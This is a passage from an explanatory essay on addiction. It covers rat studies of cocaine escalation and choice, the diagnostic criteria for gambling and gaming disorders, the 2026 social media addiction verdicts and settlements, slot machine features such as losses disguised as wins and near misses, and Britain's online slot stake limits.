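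Later findings mostly agree. *Dissociation Between Incubation of Cocaine Craving and Anxiety-Related Behaviors* found that rats worked harder for cocaine after intermittent access than after continuous access, and sought it more both one day and 21 days after it was withdrawn. But the paper also cites another experiment in which craving grew similarly after both schedules, possibly because those rats had first learned to press a lever for the company of another rat.

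*Dissociation of intake and incentive sensitization during intermittent- and continuous-access heroin self-administration* (2025) extended the comparison to heroin. Males with intermittent access took less heroin than males with continuous access but worked about equally hard for it. Females in the two groups took similar amounts, but those with intermittent access worked more persistently as the doses got smaller. The experiment had no group with only brief continuous access, so it can't show how much either schedule raised motivation above the level expected after limited exposure.

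Rats can escalate their cocaine intake even when their access is intermittent. In *Cocaine-induced plasticity, motivation, and cue responsivity do not differ*, rats bred to be prone to obesity and rats bred to resist it both took most of their cocaine in the first minute of each period of access, and both increased their intake over the sessions. Only the obesity-prone rats became more motivated to get cocaine, so rats can take more of a drug without becoming willing to work harder for it.

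A pause may restore liking, as it does for macaroni, and so remove one reason to escalate. But if Robinson and Berridge are right, pauses between binges of an addictive drug also strengthen wanting. Someone who spaced out doses to keep enjoying the drug could end up wanting it more than someone who took it continuously.

### Sweet water instead

Most people who try addictive drugs do not become addicted. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, while under 4 per cent of patients who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. This is a bigger problem for the original opponent-process theory than for sensitisation, which applies only to vulnerable people. Solomon and Corbit thought addiction resulted from a healthy system working normally, which implies that anyone who uses a drug often enough should be at risk. Koob and Le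 Moal later allowed for genetic and developmental differences in vulnerability.

Rats are useful for studying addiction because experimenters can give them all the same access to a drug, whereas people who don't become addicted may just have used too little of it. But the rats in the long-access experiments had nothing to do except take cocaine, and Ahmed came to doubt that taking it under those conditions was a sign of compulsion.

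He and his colleagues therefore gave rats two levers. One delivered cocaine and the other a short drink of water sweetened with saccharin. In each session the rats first tried each lever twice on its own, then chose between them at least eight times, usually at ten-minute intervals. When both rewards were available, the 43 rats in the first experiment came to prefer the sweet water and almost completely ignored the cocaine. Raising the dose to just below the level that causes convulsions did not change this.

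The researchers also tested rats that had escalated their cocaine use over several weeks of long access. Most of them clearly preferred the sweet water by the second day. When rats could start each choice themselves, they typically drank their fill, then paused for more than five minutes without taking cocaine. The same rats injected about ten doses an hour when there was no sweet water. Diazepam, which makes sweet tastes more pleasant to rats, strengthened their preference for the water, so their choices seem to have depended on how good it tasted.

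Of 184 rats tested over five years, only 16 preferred cocaine. They kept choosing it even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar. Heavier cocaine use beforehand did not clearly make this preference more common. Ahmed writes that he too once believed long access would turn most rats into compulsive users. He compares the 16 rats to the minority of human users who become addicted, and notes that cocaine-dependent volunteers in laboratory studies clearly prefer the drug to money. But a rat choosing between cocaine and a drink is only a simple model of a person choosing between cocaine and a job or a family.

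About 70 per cent of rats with long access escalate their intake, but fewer than one in ten of the rats in the choice tests preferred cocaine to a sweet drink. Escalation is therefore a poor sign of addiction in rats. Much of it may depend on the empty cage, where a rat whose reward system has become less responsive can compensate only by taking more cocaine.

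## How gambling and gaming became recognised addictions

Psychiatrists diagnose addiction by counting problems from a list, not by how much a person takes or whether the amount is rising. American psychiatrists use DSM-5, the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the other main list, the International Classification of Diseases, whose current edition is ICD-11.

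Both manuals now include addictions without a drug, and these are a useful test of the escalation argument. A drinker may need more alcohol partly because the liver breaks it down faster. A gambler has no drug to break down, so if the old bets no longer thrill, the gambler's response to betting must have changed. But it is hard to show that the thrill has faded and that the gambler isn't raising the stakes for some other reason.

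### Eleven criteria for drugs and alcohol

DSM-5 has eleven criteria for a substance use disorder, in four groups:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Impaired control | Taking more than intended, or for longer; failing to cut down; spending a great deal of time on the drug; craving it |
| Social problems | Failing to meet obligations at work, school or home; continuing despite trouble with other people; giving up other activities |
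| Risky use | Using in dangerous situations; continuing despite physical or psychological harm |
| Effects of the drug | Tolerance; withdrawal |

A person must meet at least two of these criteria within a year, and the pattern must cause significant impairment or distress. *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* explains that two or three criteria make a mild disorder, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one.

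A person can meet the minimum of two criteria without tolerance or withdrawal, since 36 of the 55 possible pairs include neither. Tolerance alone is not enough. Tolerance and withdrawal together would be, but DSM-5 does not count either in a patient who takes a medicine as prescribed. A woman who has taken morphine for months after an accident may come to need a higher dose and feel ill if she misses one. If she follows her doctor's instructions and has no other symptoms, she has no disorder. The previous edition made such cases confusing by calling one of its diagnoses "dependence", a word doctors also use for the body's adjustment to a drug.

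People can also take more than they intended without escalating. Someone who plans to have two drinks every Friday and always has six exceeds the plan by the same amount each week.

### Why gambling moved in 2013

The American diagnostic manual, the DSM, first recognised pathological gambling in 1980, as an impulse-control disorder. According to *Video Game Addiction in Gambling Disorder*, the psychiatrists who prepared DSM-5 considered gambling alongside internet gaming, general internet use, shopping, exercise and work. They accepted only gambling as an addiction and moved it into the same chapter as drugs and alcohol.

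*Disordered gambling* summarises the reasons for recognising gambling disorder as an addiction. The disorder resembles drug addiction in its symptoms, which include craving, tolerance and withdrawal, and in its heritability, the other disorders that accompany it, and the results of cognitive tests and brain scans. Studying gamblers might also help with the long-standing problem of separating the causes of addiction from the effects of drugs on brain scans. Many drugs damage the brain, so an unusual scan from a cocaine user may show either. Gambling puts no drug into the brain, although many gamblers also drink or smoke.

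*Health-Related, Social and Cognitive Factors Explaining Gambling Addiction* lists nine criteria for gambling disorder, four of which are required for a diagnosis. The tolerance criterion is needing to bet more and more money to get the desired excitement, and the nearest equivalent to withdrawal is being restless or irritable when trying to stop. The others are failed attempts to cut down, preoccupation with gambling, gambling when distressed, returning to win back losses, lying about gambling, endangering a relationship or job, and relying on other people for money.

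DSM-5 also lowered the threshold for diagnosing gambling disorder from five criteria to four and dropped a criterion about illegal acts. *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria* compared the old and new rules in 3,247 people from Canada, the United States and Spain, some in treatment for gambling and others from the general public. The new rules did slightly better, mainly because the lower threshold missed fewer people with the disorder. But telling patients from the general public is easier than judging doubtful cases.

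The tolerance criterion describes people who raise their stakes to get the excitement they want, but that reason is hard to check. Suppose a man has lost £500 in £10 bets and starts betting £100 at a time to win the money back quickly. A £10 bet may excite him as much as it ever did, but his betting records would look the same if he had raised his stakes because small bets had become dull.

### How gaming followed

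The psychiatrists behind DSM-5 listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, not as an accepted addiction. *Psychometric Assessment and Gender Invariance of the Polish Version*, a study of a gaming questionnaire, gives the nine proposed criteria, of which a player must meet five for a diagnosis. The criteria are preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, failed attempts to control play, loss of other interests, continuing despite problems, deceiving others, playing to escape a bad mood, and endangering a relationship, job or education. Most have close counterparts in the criteria for gambling or drug addiction.

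The WHO, by contrast, included gaming disorder in ICD-11 after a four-year consultation, which *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* describes. Its member states adopted the new edition in 2019. The diagnosis has three features, all of which must normally be present for at least a year: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued gaming despite serious harm. ICD-11 defines gambling disorder by the same three features.

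| | Substance use disorder | Gambling disorder | Internet gaming disorder | Gaming disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | DSM-5 | DSM-5 | DSM-5, for further study | ICD-11 |
| Criteria needed | 2 of 11 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 | All 3 |
| Tolerance | Counts, not required | Counts, not required | Counts, not required | Not a criterion |
| Withdrawal | Counts, not required | Counts, not required | Counts, not required | Not a criterion |

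*The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* reproduces the ICD-11 wording, in which the third feature of gaming disorder is "continuation or escalation" of gaming despite its consequences. Escalation is only one of the two alternatives, so a player whose hours never change can meet this feature.

Aarseth and colleagues objected to the WHO's proposal in a 2017 open debate paper. They argued that the research behind it was of low quality, that the proposal relied too heavily on criteria for drugs and gambling, and that researchers did not agree on the symptoms. They also feared that a formal diagnosis would add to a moral panic and lead doctors to treat healthy children who played a lot. Gaming industry associations also opposed the diagnosis, while many psychiatrists and psychologists welcomed it.

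*Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* reports supporters' reply that a clear definition need not affect most players and would make it easier to help those who come to harm. The ICD-11 wording partly addresses the worry about healthy children, because it requires significant impairment in family life, education, work or another important area, but it does not address the complaint about weak research. How a disorder is classified also matters in practice, because it affects whether doctors recognise it, whether insurers pay for treatment and what researchers study, as *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* points out.

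Expert opinion has since largely sided with critics of the borrowed criteria. Castro-Calvo and colleagues (2021) asked 29 international experts to rate the proposed criteria over several rounds. The experts endorsed impaired control, continued gaming despite harm and impairment in daily life, but agreed that tolerance does not distinguish problem players from keen ones. They relied on clinical experience and did not test the criteria on patients. In late 2025, *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, by Musetti, Floros and colleagues, still described a debate over whether the diagnoses are valid and whether they apply across cultures.

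### More of what?

The experts' doubts about tolerance make sense given what players say they need more of. *Generalised Versus Specific Internet Use-Related Addiction Problems* found that gamers wanted more time, but also more skill, a stronger sense of progress, higher scores and levels, and more recognition from other players, such as a better rank in their guild. The equivalent for social network users was posting more and watching for more likes and comments.

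Players can spend more and more time on a game without enjoying it any less. Suppose a player enjoys finishing one level each day. The first level takes half an hour, and each later level takes 10 per cent longer than the one before. By the twentieth day the player needs about three hours, even if finishing a level is as satisfying as ever, because the designer has raised the difficulty and the player has kept the same goal. A guild that expects its members to turn up for long group battles can also increase playing time, because members feel a duty to the group.

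Easier access can also increase use. In *Diagnostic Criteria for Problematic Internet Use among U.S. University Students*, 55.6 per cent of participants said they felt a need to spend more and more time online to be satisfied, which sounds like tolerance. In focus groups, however, they attributed their growing use to how easy the internet was to reach, especially on phones with unlimited data. Their use may therefore have grown without the internet becoming less satisfying, as when someone gets a smartphone and starts reading the news on the bus.

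Some evidence does suggest that gamers develop tolerance. *Altered reward processing in pathological computer gamers* cites a study in which students who met criteria for gaming disorder reported a steeper rise in playing time than other students. The paper attributes tolerance to habituation, but growing wanting would explain the steeper rise just as well. Questionnaires that count tolerance as a symptom also make this result more likely, because people who report tolerance are more likely to meet the criteria. According to *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria*, other researchers testing the Compulsive Internet Use Scale found so little sign of tolerance that they left it out.

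Pornography is a more likely example of fading pleasure, since men's arousal falls when they see the same erotic slides repeatedly, and the internet offers almost unlimited new material. *Problematic pornography use and novel patterns of escalating use* suggests that this novelty underlies tolerance, long binges and "tab-jumping" (switching rapidly between clips). If so, viewers escalate mainly by seeking new material, which may or may not be more extreme. The paper acknowledges that people may also watch more out of sexual curiosity. It surveyed people only once, so it could not track how much anyone liked pornography as their use grew.

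*Online Sex Addiction* reports that 19 of 23 men who had sought help for their sexual use of the internet met every criterion for addiction, including tolerance and withdrawal. Men who seek help are the most likely to have such symptoms, so the study shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Most people who use pornography report no problem with it.

The evidence for withdrawal is weaker. *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria* notes that nobody has demonstrated a biological change to match the withdrawal that gamblers and internet users describe. That alone doesn't rule out addiction, since cocaine withdrawal is also fairly mild. A greater difficulty is that gamers often describe irritability after a forced stop, which may be ordinary frustration at being interrupted, like a teenager's annoyance when a parent takes away a novel ten pages from the end.

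*Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms* randomly assigned regular users to give up pornography for a week or carry on as usual. Overall, those who gave it up had no more craving, low mood or other withdrawal symptoms than the rest. A further analysis found more craving among those who gave it up if they had both scored high for problematic use and watched daily. This is consistent with a small group having a real difficulty, but the finding needs repeating because it came from an extra analysis.

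### Two players

*The Reciprocal Relationships Among Impulsivity, Self-Control, Gaming Time, and Internet Gaming Disorder* cites emerging evidence that many intensive players never develop internet gaming disorder or suffer harm from gaming. Two invented cases show how the diagnostic criteria apply to heavy players.

A student plays an online game for five hours a week in January. In March she joins a competitive team, and by July she is playing for 35 hours a week. She says casual matches no longer satisfy her, and she thinks about tactics over breakfast. She might meet two criteria on the American list, tolerance and preoccupation, but the threshold is five. She has none of the three features in ICD-11, because she has passed her exams, still sees her friends, and cuts back to eight hours without difficulty when term starts.

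Suppose a man has played a video game for 30 hours a week for three years, without ever increasing his hours. The hours fitted around his lectures when he was a student, but then he took a job with early shifts. He now meets five of the American criteria: he has tried several times to cut down and failed, given up football, lied to his girlfriend about working late, kept playing despite two warnings about lateness, and lost the job. If this has gone on for a year, he also meets the ICD-11 definition. He may enjoy the game as much as he did at the start, but the same 30 hours now do him far more harm.

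### "Addictive" platforms in court

Neither manual lists an addiction to social media, but American courts have had to consider the idea. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had used both platforms compulsively as a child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half of the award was punitive and that Meta had to pay 70 per cent of it. MLex, a legal news service, reports that her lawyers said the jury had split ten to two.

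As Huamani and Ortutay (2026) explain in *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*, the jurors had to decide whether the companies had been negligent and whether that negligence was a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's harm. They did not have to diagnose her. The judge told them to ignore the content of the posts and videos, because federal law shields companies from liability for what users post. Her lawyers therefore focused on design features such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos and constant notifications. The companies pointed to abuse at home and said none of her therapists had named social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube added that she had watched its endless feed of short videos for only about a minute a day on average.

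Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished in court between clinical addiction and "problematic use", which he defined as spending more time on Instagram than one feels good about (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*). He also argued that even 16 hours in one day would not show addiction (Macquarie University, 2026, *Zuckerberg borrows Big Tobacco playbook in landmark social media addiction trial*). He is right that neither diagnostic manual sets a limit in hours, but his definition of problematic use comes close to impaired control, the first feature of the ICD-11 addictions.

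Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. One answer is that they may want it without much liking it. Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. That sounds like wanting, although her testimony can't show whether the likes pleased her less than before. There is clearer evidence that the company sought to escalate use, since in 2015 Zuckerberg wrote to executives about a goal of increasing teenagers' screen time by 12 per cent.

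MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026. By mid-July both companies were appealing, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Settlements have kept other juries from deciding the question. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with two teenagers in November, a week after jury selection began in the second Los Angeles trial. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with them, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of other suits by individuals and school districts continue.

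The largest settlement came in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay a coalition of states up to $17 billion over ten years. About 30 per cent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying a matching sum (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A federal judge has since approved the deal with 29 of the states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

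Under the settlement described in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to six in the morning, and only a parent can lift either. These rules apply to every young user, with or without symptoms, so they will restrict some who have no problem and are no substitute for a diagnosis. Meta must also stop showing under-18s the number of likes. If young users need more reactions from other people, as the interviews on social networking suggest, hiding the count may do more to prevent escalation than limiting the hours.

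## Slot machines

In the Los Angeles trial over Instagram and YouTube, the plaintiff's lawyer accused the companies of designing their apps to behave like "digital casinos". The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied machine gambling in Las Vegas, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that her research supports the comparison, because major features of social media have roots in the gambling industry. Slot machines are easier to study than social media because each spin has a price, a result and a fixed chance of winning, and researchers can change one feature of a machine at a time.

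### Why unpredictable rewards keep people playing

A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that decides which responses earn a reward. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the reward comes after a set number of responses, such as every fifth peck at a key. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number varies around an average. Food might follow the second peck, then the ninth after that, then the fourth, in an order the experimenter has set in advance. On a random-ratio schedule, every response has the same chance of a reward. Slot machines work this way, so a win is no more likely after fifty losses than after another win. The psychologist B. F. Skinner classed slot machines as variable-ratio schedules in 1953. He thought their lights and sounds mattered less than the schedule.

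Psychologists measure how persistent a habit is by stopping the reward and recording how long the responses continue, a procedure called extinction. If a pigeon has always received food on every fifth peck, it has evidence of a change the first time a fifth peck brings nothing. If each peck instead has a one-in-five chance of food, ten pecks in a row will bring nothing about 11 per cent of the time, so the bird needs a much longer run of failures before it has good evidence that the food has stopped. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019), pigeons trained at one in five kept pecking after the food stopped, averaging between 570 and 780 pecks over five sessions. The experiment had no group rewarded after a fixed number of pecks, so it can't show how much of this persistence came from unpredictability.

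A random schedule also has no natural stopping point. Animals rewarded after a fixed number of responses tend to pause after each reward, when the next one is furthest away, but every spin of a slot machine has the same chance of winning.

Another explanation uses the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose a machine pays $9 on one spin in ten, so the average payout is 90 cents. Once a player has learned this, a win gives an error of +$8.10 and a loss gives −$0.90. A machine that returned exactly 90 cents every time would soon give no error. Because the payouts are random, a win can still surprise someone who has played for years. If pleasure depends on such errors, as some formal models assume, wins should resist adaptation. But the errors average zero over many spins, so the frequent small disappointments would cancel out the pleasure of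 the occasional win.

Prediction errors explain slow extinction less well. In the simplest learning model, each unrewarded response reduces the expected reward by the same fraction, whether the reward used to be certain or rare. To explain why habits learned on a random schedule last longer, a model must also include the animal's judgement of whether the rules have changed.

### Sixty dollars an hour

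Someone who spins 600 times an hour at a dollar a spin, on a machine that keeps 10 per cent of all bets, loses 60 dollars an hour on average. Doubling the speed, the stake or the house's share doubles the average loss. But the player sees a mix of wins and losses rather than a steady loss, and that mix depends heavily on how the bet is divided.

Modern machines let people bet on many lines across the reels at once. In Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010), in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, researchers used a freedom of information request to get the design documents for a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania. They worked through all 259 million possible outcomes. If a player spreads the same dollar over more lines, 600 spins on that game would on average produce these results:

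| Lines played | Spins that return more than the bet | Spins that return part of the bet | Spins that return nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 569 |
| 5 | 71 | 36 | 493 |
| 9 | 73 | 82 | 445 |
| 15 | 85 | 110 | 404 |

Dixon and his colleagues call the outcomes in the third column losses disguised as wins. In their example, a player bets 75 credits across 15 lines and gets 25 back. The player has lost 50 credits, but the machine outlines the winning symbols and chimes as it counts up the 25. When a spin returns nothing, the machine goes quiet. With 15 lines, about 195 spins an hour set off the winning sounds and graphics, and more than half of those spins lose money.

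Betting on extra lines doesn't improve the odds. *The maximum rewards at the minimum price* (Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates this with a game designed to have only 36 possible outcomes. The game returns 33 credits for every 36 bet, or 91.7 per cent, however many lines the player bets on. With one line, 4 of the 36 outcomes trigger a celebration. With five lines, 18 do, but 13 of those are losses. Across all 36 outcomes, a player who bets one credit per line loses 3 credits with one line and 15 with five.

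Harrigan and colleagues cite interviews with 180 Australian players, many of whom said they usually bet the minimum per line on the maximum number of lines. This makes rewards as frequent as possible, which is a form of escalation, although most of the added rewards are not real.

### Losses that feel like wins

Dixon and colleagues tested whether the disguise works by having 46 students who had not played casino slot machines in the past year play Lobstermania while electrodes recorded their heart rate and the sweat on their fingers. Among the 40 students with usable sweat recordings, the sweat response was about as strong after a disguised loss as after a win, and weaker after an ordinary loss. However, the students' hearts slowed more after real wins than after either kind of loss. The students were playing with money the researchers had given them.

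Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013) later tested the sounds on 96 regular and occasional gamblers in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*. Each person played 200 spins with winning sounds and 200 without, and each set contained 28 real wins and 28 disguised losses. On average, players thought they had won more than they bet on 36 spins with sound and 33 without. Nearly three-quarters preferred the set with sound, and players rated it as more exciting but no more pleasant. This suggests that players can prefer a way of playing that they don't find more pleasant, although pleasantness was measured with a single question.

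If sounds help to disguise a loss, changing them should make the loss easier to recognise. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) played negative sounds after disguised losses. Players then responded to these losses more as they did to ordinary losses, and gave lower estimates of how often they had won.

Disguised losses might keep people playing for longer. Boing Boing quotes researchers who describe an experiment in which people gambled for longer during a losing streak if they had won many small amounts beforehand. Disguised losses could have the same effect if players mistake them for wins, but the researchers had yet to test this prediction.

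### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. A basketball player can learn from a shot that hits the rim, but a gambler can't use a near miss on a slot machine to predict the next spin.

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, built a game with two reels and six pictures. The player or the computer chose a picture on the left reel, and the right reel then spun. The player won 50p if it stopped on the same picture (a one in six chance). Stopping one position away was a near miss (two in six), and anything else was a full miss (three in six).

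After each spin, 40 volunteers rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue. When they had chosen the picture themselves, near misses pleased them less than full misses but increased their desire to continue. This increase came mainly from spins in which the picture passed through the winning position and stopped just beyond it. Near misses did not increase motivation when the computer had chosen the picture. Brain scans of a second group of 15 people showed that near misses activated the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, which also responded to wins.

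A prediction error might explain part of this. As the reel slows, the player starts to expect a win, then doesn't get one. But Clark and colleagues point out that this does not explain why an unpleasant disappointment should make people keener to play, or why it matters who chose the picture. They suggest that players respond to near misses with a way of learning that suits games of skill. A darts player who narrowly misses the bullseye has reason to think the next throw might hit it, and gamblers who choose their own picture may feel they are improving in the same way.

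Later research only partly confirms that wanting and liking separate after a near miss, with wanting rising and liking falling. Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, again found that near misses made people want to continue. They also made people play faster and bet more on the next spin. But people rated near misses as more pleasant than full misses, the opposite of what Clark and colleagues had found.

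It is more doubtful that near misses keep people playing longer. Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the studies often cited as proof and found problems in several. In one, a near miss came before every win in the first phase, so players had good reason to take it as a promising sign. Another found that people persisted longest when 30 per cent of spins were near misses. But they averaged only about ten spins, compared with six or seven at other rates, and a few very persistent people could have produced the difference.

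Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test. Students paid 5 cents a play for a one-in-five chance of 40 cents, so on average they made money. After 300 plays the wins stopped without warning. Some students saw near misses in place of the wins, and others saw losses that looked less like wins. Among the 178 who kept playing after that, the two groups did not differ reliably in how long they persisted, and neither did pigeons in a similar experiment. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* lists a replication with scratch cards, in which near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought.

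Near misses therefore seem to strengthen wanting briefly and may speed up the next bet, but the evidence that they prolong gambling is weak. Most of these experiments were short and did not specifically recruit problem gamblers, who might respond differently.

### Faster games

*The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed eleven studies. Gamblers generally preferred faster games and found them more exciting, but the effects on their behaviour were less consistent. In an Australian laboratory, 24 gamblers played more games when each took 3.5 seconds instead of 5, but did not spend significantly more. A study of 779 gamblers in real venues found that the same change in speed had little effect on how long they played or how much they lost.

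Speed may matter more to people who already have a gambling problem. In a Danish experiment, 60 per cent of pathological gamblers continued a game with a two-second cycle until the researchers told them to stop, compared with 7 per cent of other gamblers. Each group had only 15 people. The pathological gamblers also played a slower version for longer than the other gamblers did, so their persistence did not depend on the fastest speed.

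In other experiments, problem gamblers persisted no longer than anyone else when they had to pause for five seconds between bets. Harris and Griffiths could not tell whether the pause gave people time to think or just made the game less enjoyable. Either way, it did not make the next bet more attractive, as a break from eating macaroni does for the next helping.

### What the designers wanted

Schüll's main finding in *Addiction by Design*, which draws on fifteen years of research in Las Vegas, was that the slot machine industry aims to keep people playing. She describes machines designed to maximise "time on device", or how long a customer stays at the machine. According to *Assembly*, a school's report of a talk she gave, profits depend on the length and volume of play. A casino can earn more from someone who makes small bets for hours than from someone who makes a few large ones. Schüll's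 earlier paper, *Digital Gambling* (2005), linked features that absorb players to features that take their money faster.

Designers also knew about disguised losses. Dixon and colleagues quote two of Schüll's interviewees. One said, "Positive reinforcement hides loss." The other described players "putting 25 in and winning 15 back" while feeling they were winning all the time.

Suppliers have made slot machines more stimulating. According to Dixon and colleagues' study of sound, the machines had about fifteen sound effects until the early 1990s and about 400 by 2004. Some machines now let people bet on as many as 100 lines. Suppliers may have added these features because players tired of the old machines, but competition for customers would also explain them. A player can use a more stimulating machine without choosing to seek more stimulation.

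An opinion piece in SBC News (2025), a gambling trade publication, argued that people enter casinos "knowingly", whereas some mobile games hide gambling mechanics behind entertainment. This is a fair criticism of those games, but even experienced gamblers, who know that slot machines take money, overestimated how often they were winning.

### Higher stakes or longer play

Players can escalate by raising their stakes, playing more often or playing for longer. Online casinos record every bet, so their records are better evidence of escalation than players' memories. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* describes a study of such records that identified a group of gamblers with an unusually high share of self-reported problem gamblers. This group bet more often and more intensively than others, and their stakes followed a "sawtooth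 pattern". This may mean that their stakes repeatedly climbed and fell back, whereas we would expect a steady rise if they were making up for a fading thrill.

Chasing losses might produce such a pattern. *Winning and losing in online gambling* defines it as continuing or intensifying gambling to recover earlier losses, within a session or by coming back later. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) proposed five ways to detect it in casino accounts, including repeated deposits during a session and regularly emptying the account. These measures, like the betting records of the man who went from £10 bets to £100 bets, can't show whether the old stake had become dull.

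Some heavy players seem to gamble to shut out everything else rather than for the thrill of winning. Mollie, a hotel worker whom Schüll interviewed, played video poker in two-day binges that used up her wages, and cashed in her life insurance for more money to play. According to MIT News, she told Schüll that she played to stay in a "machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win.

Psychologists have compared this zone to flow, the effortless absorption of a musician or climber, and call it "dark flow" because people in it may spend more than they planned. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* reports that problem gamblers in this state feel good and pay attention to almost nothing else. It also suggests that dark flow may relieve anxiety or depression. Players may therefore enjoy the absorption itself, or value it mainly because it stops them feeling bad. Either way,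 they feel better while they play, even if they take little pleasure in winning.

Someone who seeks absorption has a reason to keep the stakes low. At 600 spins an hour and a 10 per cent house share, $100 lasts on average about an hour and forty minutes at a dollar a spin, and nearly seven hours at 25 cents. A thrill-seeker whose excitement has faded might raise the stake, but a person like Mollie would do better to lower it and play for longer. Taking a break would interrupt her absorption, though it might refresh the thrill for someone who plays for excitement.

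### Britain's limits on online slots

British law set no maximum stake for online slots until 2025. The UK government was concerned that this could lead to runaway losses. According to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*, a limit of £5 per game took effect for all adults on 9 April 2025, followed by a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 on 21 May. A separate rule requires at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one game and the next.

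A stake limit directly restricts one way of chasing losses, which is to double the stake after every loss in the hope that a single win will recover the money. A man who starts at £1 would need to bet £64 after six losses in a row, but a £5 limit prevents him from doubling after the third loss. He can still play 1,440 games an hour, and if the casino keeps 5 per cent of stakes, betting the maximum every time would cost him £360 an hour on average.

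Some evidence favoured a limit. The Australian study of 779 gamblers also tested machines with a maximum bet of $1 instead of $10. Harrigan and colleagues quote its conclusion that, of the changes it tested, only the lower maximum was likely to reduce harm.

The Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026 (published May 2026)* (2026) covers operators with about 70 per cent of the online market. The table compares the last three months before the limits with the same months a year later. The amounts per account and per spin are calculated from the report's totals.

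| Online slots | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players' total losses | £689 million | £773 million |
| Spins | 23.4 billion | 25.1 billion |
| Active accounts in an average month | 4.5 million | 4.8 million |
| Losses per active account per month | £50.57 | £53.59 |
| Losses per spin | 2.9p | 3.1p |
| Average session | 17 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Sessions over an hour | 10.1 million | 8.9 million |

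Players lost more in total after the limits because there were more accounts and the average loss per account rose. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*, reports that online casinos' yield, roughly what customers lose, rose by 14.8 per cent to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026.

Losses might have risen even faster without the limits, so these figures do not prove that the limits failed. If operators keep about 5 per cent of stakes, a loss of 3p a spin implies an average stake of about 60p, so the limits would not affect most spins. People who used to bet £20 at a time may be losing much less, but an average across millions of accounts can't show it. The fall in long sessions looks encouraging, but the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) warns that some operators changed how they measure sessions. It also says that this data series has ended, which will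 make the longer-term effects harder to follow.

Britain's next rules cover machines in physical venues and address several of the features that researchers have tested. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, reports that new machines in the category concerned must have time and loss limits and show players their net position. They may not have turbo or slam-stop features, which let people speed up a game or stop the reels early. Evans (2026), in *Personal limits to be mandatory in new gaming machine standards*, adds that the machines must alert staff in real time. Showing net position could make disguised losses easier to notice, since a player who bets £1 and gets 40p back would see the total fall by 60p. Existing machines are exempt, so customers can still play without these protections for as long as venues keep those machines.

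## Highly processed food and the food addiction dispute

Like slot machine makers, who kept adding sounds, food companies can add sugar, fat and salt whether or not customers have tired of the old recipe. Critics of the food industry often explain why this works with the concept of a supernormal stimulus, a term from the study of animal behaviour for an artificial object that provokes a stronger response than the natural one it imitates.

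The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous with experiments on birds in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on their parent's bill. Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands near its tip than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers that could choose between a normal egg and a dummy several times its size usually tried to sit on the dummy. The birds seem to respond to a few simple features, such as redness or size. No real egg is that big, so there was no selection pressure for an upper limit on the size they prefer.

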